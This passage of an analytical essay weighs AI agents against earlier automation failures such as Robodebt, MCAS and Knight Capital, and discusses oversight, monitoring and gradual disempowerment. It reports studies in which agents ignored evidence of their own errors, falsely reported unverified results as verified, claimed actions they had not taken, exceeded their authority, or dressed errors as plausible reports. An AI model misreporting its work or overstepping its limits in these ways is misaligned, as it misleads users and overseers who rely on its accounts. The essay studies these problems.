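| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls, with software that can keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

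The rate fell about sixtyfold between the first generation and the fourth, but automation does not explain the whole fall. Airbus also credits regulation, better training and a stronger safety culture, all of which changed over the same decades. Comparing the third generation with the fourth is fairer because both rates cover the same ten years. The third generation's rate is a little over three times the fourth's, and some of that difference may come from which airlines fly the older aircraft and where.

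The figures for particular kinds of accident come closer to isolating the effect of the technology, because the accidents that became rarer were the ones the new equipment was meant to prevent. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground was 87 per cent lower in the third generation of aircraft than in the second. The third generation introduced better navigation displays and terrain warnings. The rate of fatal accidents from loss of control was 91 per cent lower in the fourth generation than in the third. The fourth introduced flight envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits.

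Only the second of these gains is good evidence about delegated authority, because a terrain warning leaves the decision to the pilots, whereas envelope protection can override them. Software of this kind pushed down the nose of Qantas Flight 72, but envelope protection has probably prevented far more harm than it has caused.

Airbus has an interest in these figures, since its own aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Its count leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including that crash would raise the fourth generation's rate only slightly, because fourth-generation aircraft now make about 21 million flights a year.

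Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, whose aircraft made about 14 million flights in 2025. If they had made that many in each of the past ten years, the two MCAS crashes would account for about 0.014 of the generation's 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, or about a tenth. That is a terrible record for one piece of software on one model, but the generation as a whole was still far safer than the one before it.

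### How much did automation help share trading?

Economists have come closer to measuring what automation did for stock markets. In 2011 Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld published *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, where liquidity means how easily people can trade without moving the price. They studied a change the New York Stock Exchange made in 2003, when software began updating the price quotes that staff had posted by hand. This let trading programs react much faster. The exchange made the change for some stocks before others, so the researchers could compare stocks that had the new system with those still waiting for it.

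The researchers found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between the best buying and selling prices, most clearly for large stocks. That gap is a cost to anyone who trades. This is stronger evidence of cause than the airline figures, since training and regulation did not change stock by stock on the same timetable. But share prices were generally rising during the study, and the researchers left open whether the programs would help as much in a turbulent or falling market.

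Later work suggests that whether high-speed traders help during sharp price moves depends on how widespread the moves are. In 2018 Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues reported that these traders tended to supply liquidity when a single stock's price moved sharply, but took more than they supplied when several stocks did so at once. The programs can therefore save investors a little on nearly every trade and still be unhelpful on an afternoon like that of the Flash Crash.

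Airlines and stock exchanges are not a fair sample of automation either. Regulators have watched them closely for decades, which produced reliable data and probably also made them safer. Errors in automated welfare are harder to count, because a wrong refusal that nobody appeals looks like a correct one in the records. The airline and trading figures show that delegation can do a lot of good under close supervision, but not how often AI agents would fail in benefits offices.

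### Could a language model have noticed the mistake?

The famous failures may also make AI look worse than it is because the older systems had a weakness that AI might not share. Robodebt's software could not detect results that made no sense, so it calculated debts even when a person's annual total was consistent with their fortnightly reports. MCAS could not check whether an angle-of-attack reading was plausible.

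A current language model would very probably identify the problem with averaging if asked whether an annual total proves what a person earned in a given fortnight. That would be weak evidence that it could identify the next bad rule, because its training data probably includes accounts of Robodebt. The department would also have had no reason to ask such an open question, and would have told the model to calculate the debts.

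Narrow instructions can lead a model to leave out a danger it would otherwise report. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and a more urgent danger, such as air trapped around a collapsed lung. When Shin asked four models for all the important findings, they reported the danger nearly every time. When he asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the danger in 8 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. When he told them to report the nodule and nothing else, none of the four mentioned the danger.

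More capable models differed sharply on a smaller set of 24 cases. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 mentioned the danger in 83 to 96 per cent of cases despite the narrow instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 9 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 never did, although many of GPT-5's answers were empty and Shin excluded them. The study had only one author and used AI models to score the answers, but it gives some reason to think that whether a model mentions a danger depends on how its developer trained it as well as on how capable it is.

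Shin also found a remedy that takes fairly little extra work. He gave a second model each narrow report and the original description, and asked what the report had left out. The second model found the missing danger in all 24 cases, but it also raised a false alarm about three of another 24 reports that had left out nothing urgent.

### When a wrong number looks normal

The A330 on Flight 72 had a different problem, a false reading in the usual format. AI agents face a similar problem when a software tool returns a wrong number without an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by secretly interfering with the tools of six models as they did tasks such as booking travel and trading shares. Sometimes the tool reported an error, and sometimes it returned a plausible but false value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 per cent.

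The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool reported an error, and in 58.8 per cent when it returned a false value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the tool had worked properly. If they would have raised that many unrelated alarms in any case, the share of false values they really noticed was about

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)

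or 44 per cent. A fixed program with no check for such values would have noticed none of them. On the other hand, a person might also have missed some, since a price that is 20 per cent too high often looks perfectly ordinary.

Newer models than those Kraishan tested also have trouble. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71 per cent of tasks when every tool worked. When a tool's first answer was plausible but wrong, the model completed only 7 per cent, although calling the tool again would have produced the right answer.

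It is less clear how much a warning helps. Two of the models did no better when Kraishan told them to check every result. Zhu and colleagues warned their models more specifically that tools might fail and advised them on how to recover, and Gemini's success rate rose from 7 to 43 per cent. Bigger models may not solve the problem quickly. Among the open models that Zhu and colleagues compared, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on ordinary tasks but only about five in recovering from faults.

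AI agents don't always act on problems they notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 68 runs in which the record contained evidence of the agent's mistake before the failure became apparent. The agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. But all these runs had gone wrong, so they can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, just as Robodebt can't show how often governments do.

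### Which old failures might AI reduce, and which might it add?

AI has least to offer where engineers can specify a contradiction in advance. Boeing repaired MCAS by having it compare two sensors, which takes a few lines of ordinary code and works the same way every time. A language model is more useful for contradictions nobody thought to list, such as a debt that conflicts with a claimant's letter about when she lost her job.

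The same flexibility can hide a mistake. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied an AI assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and found that the language model sometimes turned an error into a fluent, plausible report. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but people reading its output caught about 70 per cent of the silent failures. This is one person's account of one system. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) also found that silent errors were the most common symptom in the AI agent bug reports it examined.

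Robodebt's notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. An AI agent could send each person a clear, courteous explanation that happened to be false, and fewer people might challenge it.

A language model that can reject an absurd figure can also reject a true one. Suppose a musician earns nothing for eleven months and then receives A$30,000 for a film score. A fixed rule that uses each fortnight's income would handle this correctly. A language model might treat the payment as a typing error and change it without flagging the change.

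An agency could avoid much of this danger by keeping a written rule for the decisions and using a model only to question the results. This suits a fault like Robodebt's, because the same rule produced all the averaged debts and a reviewer did not need to catch every one to find the fault. If a model noticed 44 per cent of wrong debts, and its chances of noticing each were independent, it would miss ten in a row about 0.3 per cent of the time. In practice they would not be independent, since a model that overlooks the flaw in one debt may overlook it in all of them. An agency would do better to use more than one model and to ask them an open-ended question about what is wrong with each debt.

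If a reviewing model wrongly questioned 12 per cent of sound debts, as Shin's second model did with sound reports, it would raise about 104,000 false alarms in a scheme of 866,857 cases, even if every debt were sound. Officers working at the department's old rate of 20,000 files a year would need about five years to read them all. But reading a few hundred chosen at random would be enough to reveal a rule that was wrong for most people.

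Somebody would also have to be willing to act on what the officers found. A model's warning could go unread as easily as the emails about Knight's router did, unless the agency had arranged beforehand for the debts to stop after enough warnings of the same kind.

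## Is AI repeating the old pattern, only faster and harder to see?

Whether anybody acts on a warning depends more on the institution that receives it than on the software that produces it. This is the strongest reason to keep the older cases in debates about AI. Knight's staff left warning emails about their router unread. Boeing avoided simulator training because it would have made the 737 MAX harder to sell. A firm that replaces its router with an AI agent still has the same staff, rivals and wish to save money, so if these caused the harm, the cause remains.

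People who say AI is repeating an old pattern often describe that pattern as a sequence. An institution gains from automating a task, and its competitors have to follow. People then check the results less, lose the skill of doing the task themselves, and end up depending on the system. The argument is that institutions are now going through the same steps with AI, faster and in ways that are harder to notice.

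### From a local gain to dependence

Automation usually brings a real gain. Computers routed orders faster than people did by hand, and a benefits department with too few officers needs help. The person who approves the system may be right that it will help her own office.

Competition makes it hard for others to hold back. Boeing was selling the MAX against Airbus's A320neo, and airlines would have had to pay for any extra training. A benefits department has no competitors, but the Australian government had already counted Robodebt's savings in its budget, which put officials under much the same pressure.

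Competition also tends to reduce checking, for a reason that engineers call Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the time for the whole job falls from 1 to

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

Suppose a software team spends 60 per cent of its time writing code and 40 per cent reviewing it, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. The job now takes 46 per cent of the original time, and review accounts for 87 per cent of that. Even an AI that wrote code instantly would cut the remaining time by only 13 per cent, whereas halving review would cut it by 43 per cent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic in this way. Even a careful manager there who wants to go faster might look for savings in review first, because it takes up most of the remaining time.

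The loss of skill is best documented in aviation. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready the operator is to take over when it fails. Thirty years later the FAA told airlines that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Loss of skill leads to dependence when too few people can still do the work, as in the imagined agency that had kept only ten officers.

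None of the three famous failures went through the whole sequence. Officers still knew how to do the checks that Robodebt removed, and lack of practice was not the main cause of Knight's loss or the MAX crashes. The sequence combines events from several cases, and it describes a tendency that institutions can resist, as the FAA tried to do.

Competition does not always work against checking. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor at the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo, known for its caution, came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is very hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. Competition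 seems to reward checking when people can quickly trace a failure to the company responsible. A wrongly refused benefit claim that nobody appeals is closer to the social media case.

### What if institutions no longer need people's work?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes similar pressures but argues that they would lead to a new outcome. Its hypothesis is that people could lose control of society as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed anyone.

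Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought. For example, a woman can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because she has money, probably earned by working. Workers have received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of US spending. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

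If AI did most of the work, companies would pay less in wages, and people would have less to spend. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Losses in one part of society could also make losses in another harder to resist. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying the government to allow more of it, while the displaced workers have less money to oppose it.

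Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier automation did not have this effect because it either made people more productive or took over a narrow task such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic. A calculator does a sum, but someone still has to know which sum to do. People who lost one kind of work could move to more complicated work. AI might choose the sum as well as do it, and might also take over the more complicated work.

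When exchanges automated trading, floor traders lost their jobs, but the economy needed about as much human work as before. The firms that no longer needed traders still needed programmers and lawyers, and their customers were still people with wages. Under gradual disempowerment, by contrast, one institution would lose checking and skill while others were also coming to need people less.

The loss of authority could be hard to notice because people might be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can outbid them. In the relative case, every familiar economic statistic might look healthy for years.

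The older cases test part of this argument. Many people pursued under Robodebt had been out of work, so the government had little need of their labour while they were on benefits, but they won in court and got their money back. Deliberate action protected them, though it took years. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the judges, journalists and voters who helped them belonged to a society that needed workers, and that no court case can show what would happen in a society that did not.

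Oil states provide a rougher test, since a government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens. Rulers in several of these states have given their people very little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast some of the need that helped to create them. Even Norway, though, still depends on people to teach, nurse and run the oil platforms.

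The argument largely concerns what would happen if AI could replace nearly all human work, which has not happened. The claim that the loss would be effectively permanent is the least certain part, because people have won back power from governments that once ignored them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those governments still relied on human soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate.

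### Faster than what?

Terrence Hendershott and his colleagues found that algorithmic trading lowered costs on the New York Stock Exchange. They wrote that it started near zero in the mid-1990s, and cited an estimate that it made up as much as 73 per cent of US trading volume by 2009. That is an average rise of up to about five percentage points a year.

Anthropic has reported a much steeper rise in its own research. Its scale runs from level 0, where no AI takes part, to level 5, where AI works alone. At level 4, called "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's Claude models led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, and none of the work had reached level 5.

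To see what such growth would mean for oversight, compare it with the almost five months that regulators took to publish their report on the Flash Crash. The share Claude led grew at least 26-fold in about six months. At a steady rate, it would have grown in five months by a factor of

26^(5/6)

or about 15. If the two measurements were really closer to seven months apart, the factor would be about ten. An inquiry that began when AI led 1 per cent of a company's work could therefore report when it led 10 or 15 per cent. The growth can't continue like this for long, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. At the same rate, Claude would have led all of the work within about ten or eleven weeks of August.

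The figure also needs some care because Anthropic's models produced the ratings. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures, which should help.

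Even if the ratings are accurate, the share could exaggerate the change, because it counts only work that has crossed a threshold. If the pass mark in an exam is 70 and most students improve only slightly, from 68 to 71, the pass rate can jump from almost nothing to well over half. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above by August. At level 3, AI can already do large parts of a task under close direction, so a modest improvement could move a lot of work to level 4.

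Narayanan doubts that the chart shows much about the speed of progress. In a September 2026 reply, he argued that delegating tasks, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things. His example was software engineering, where many teams have come close to having AI write all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is still unclear how much better off its users are. His argument is a good reason not to infer an explosion in research from the 26 per cent figure. It matters less for delegated authority, because a company can hand over authority quickly even if it gets little in return.

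The wider economy is adopting AI much more slowly than Anthropic. Between them, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, show that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question. That is about six percentage points a year, almost the same pace at which algorithmic trading spread. The comparison is loose, because the AI figure counts firms and the trading figure counts traded shares. The AI figure also counts a firm that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that lets it approve loans.

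AI is therefore repeating the old pattern faster at the companies that build it, and probably in software development, but there is little sign of this in the average firm. An average can still hide what happens at a single firm. Knight was one broker, and a regulator in 2012 would have learned nothing about Power Peg from the industry's rate of automation.

### Many small permissions

Older transfers of authority, such as MCAS and Robodebt's averaging, were also hard to see. But each involved a few large decisions that an inquiry could later examine, such as certifying an aircraft or approving a budget measure.

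An AI agent can gain substantial authority through changes to its settings that nobody would think to send to a minister. Suppose a benefits agency starts by using an AI agent to draft letters. In March a team leader lets it send routine requests for documents without review. In May another manager, faced with a backlog, lets it mark applications as complete or incomplete. An old rule already closes any application that stays incomplete for 30 days. By June the agent can end a person's claim, although nobody decided that it should be able to refuse benefits.

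Each of these steps would probably leave a record, so in one respect this agency is easier to investigate than Knight, where people had forgotten that the old code existed. But somebody has to put the records together. An agency that kept one list of everything its agent could do, including the effects of older rules, would notice the problem in May. In this example, the problem is hard to see mostly because many people each made a small decision and saw no reason to tell the others.

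Instructions also make some of the transfer of authority harder to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent working from a vague request also decides what to report afterwards. They used 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to list 23 ways agents had departed from what users expected. Some agents exceeded their authority, and others claimed to have done things they had not done.

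Mittal and colleagues then showed examples of such failures to 73 experienced users, who thought the failures they considered most severe were also the hardest to notice. Users who had never encountered a particular failure expected it to be harder to notice than did users who had. These responses suggest that counts of reported failures will be least complete where the harm is greatest, but they are opinions about described situations and do not measure how many failures people actually miss.

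### Approval that remains only in form

Many institutions answer these worries by requiring a person to approve what the agent does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and human judgment, and concludes that this safeguard becomes less effective with use because overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires.

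A person who uses an AI agent has to do her own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, and nearly all its requests are harmless. After a while she stops reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. When she does read one, she sees the agent's proposal before forming her own view, which makes people more likely to accept it.

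Fluent language makes this worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a confident style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced software developers who supervised coding agents similarly treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. MCAS gave pilots no reasons for pushing the nose down, so they had no persuasive explanation to distract them.

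Tired reviewers may also affect later models, because companies often train language models on people's reactions to their output. If these reviewers approve bad work and developers train on those approvals, the models may learn to produce work that tired reviewers will approve.

Much of this evidence comes from other kinds of AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and some of it is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing a position and have no experiment that follows the same overseers of AI agents over several years. Their proposed remedies would be fairly easy to test. They include making people pause at important decisions, rotating reviewers before they tire, and giving them regular practice at the work itself.

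*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, looked at people using its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

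These users may have become complacent, or they may have learned to watch the agent and step in when needed. The rise in interruptions favours the second explanation, but people who give an agent longer and harder tasks would also have more to interrupt. The data cannot show whether they stopped the mistakes that would have done the most harm.

Switching off approval is better in one way than approving actions without reading them, because the records then show that no person approved what the agent did. A developer who clicks "yes" 200 times without reading leaves a record of 200 human decisions. An inquiry might later hold her responsible, while the company goes on believing that its safeguard works.

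Nobody could approve every action at Anthropic's scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. They made over a billion decisions that month. A person who spent one second on each would need almost 32 years without a break. An automated monitor checks every action before it is carried out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

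That is one in 2,000 of the flagged records, and a far smaller share of everything the agents did. The arrangement may be much safer than having people click through approvals, but it means Anthropic has also delegated most of the checking. Whether these are the right 50 cases depends on the two monitors, and readers can't tell that from the number of actions the monitors blocked.

### If the transfer is slow, can people control it?

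Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have more time than this suggests. They argue that a new AI method affects the world only after companies have turned it into a product and people have learned to use it, and that this learning takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. They took about 40 years to discover that they could rearrange the whole factory around a production line. Narayanan (2026) said in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that this kind of adaptation had not really begun for AI, even in software engineering.

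Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. They examined about 50 uses of computers to predict people's behaviour, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complicated tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious if they find out about them.

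They agree with Mitchell and colleagues about human approval more than one might expect. They think a system in which people review every AI decision will either lead the reviewers to approve decisions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on access, reversible actions, and circuit breakers like those that exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

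*AI is not normal technology* replies that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is weak evidence about the technology itself. It also disputes the claim that AI must prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with serious ones, pointing out that the US armed forces already use it widely. Narayanan and Kapoor had left military uses out of their essay because these raise different problems. That is fair for an essay, but a theory of how carefully institutions delegate is weaker if it leaves out one with so much power to do harm.

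Later evidence has also weakened some of the essay's predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity gladly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had said of an earlier experiment. But a person who reviews an agent's work often has to read the agent's own case for it, and a very persuasive agent makes the work harder to judge.

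A more serious problem is that the jobs they predict may erode the skills those jobs require. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people who spend years supervising AI will become worse at supervising it, and newcomers who never did the work themselves may not learn to judge it. The critic gives the example of chess, where the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997 and then argued for many years that a person and a computer together would beat the computer alone. According to the critic, the person no longer added anything by about 2013.

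Everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, an advantage that most work lacks. A computer cannot calculate how a benefits agency should treat a claimant who made an honest mistake, so people may keep the work of deciding what they want, but they would still have to find out whether they got it.

### How could anyone tell the difference?

If AI is only speeding up the old pattern, old remedies should still work when people apply them in time. The benefits agency could test this by planting known errors among its AI agent's decisions. If long-serving reviewers miss more of these errors than new reviewers do, but regain their accuracy with practice and more time for each file, the agency has the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. If rested, well-trained reviewers with as much time as they want still cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, neither more practice nor any other remedy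 from aviation will help.

Another sign would be whether institutions take authority back after a failure, as when regulators grounded the MAX and Australia went back to requiring better evidence than an average. If they keep doing this with AI agents after serious mistakes, the old process of correction is still working. The transfer of authority will have begun to look different from earlier automation if they respond to each mistake by adding another AI system to watch the first, and the number of people who can change an outcome keeps falling.

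Supporting Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis would require evidence from the whole economy. Workers' share of US income stayed near 60 per cent through the spread of electricity and computers. A large, lasting fall in that share while the economy grew would suggest that people were no longer finding new work that the economy needed. A fall over a year or two would not be enough, and even a lasting one could have other causes, such as weaker unions. The evidence would be stronger if governments also began to neglect the groups whose work they no longer needed, even when those groups could still vote.

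Narayanan, one of the best-known defenders of the old pattern, thinks people can stay in charge without approving every task, provided they still connect the tasks and can intervene at enough points. He has said that fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor with no person involved, would change his mind, because people could then lose that control. A rise in Anthropic's level 5 would not prove that this had happened, because AI might do every task alone while people still chose the tasks and decided what to release. A better measure would be the number of points between an idea and a released model at which a person could still say no.

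For now the evidence better fits the old pattern, which is moving very fast in a few companies and at a familiar speed elsewhere. But if every institution followed the old pattern, the result could be a new kind of transfer of authority. A clerk whose department replaced her with software in 1995 could apply to the insurance company across the road, which still needed people to read letters. Today the department might buy an AI agent for the same reasons, with the same savings in the budget and the same promises about checking. An inquiry into the department would find nothing new, because the difference would be that the insurance company had bought an agent too.
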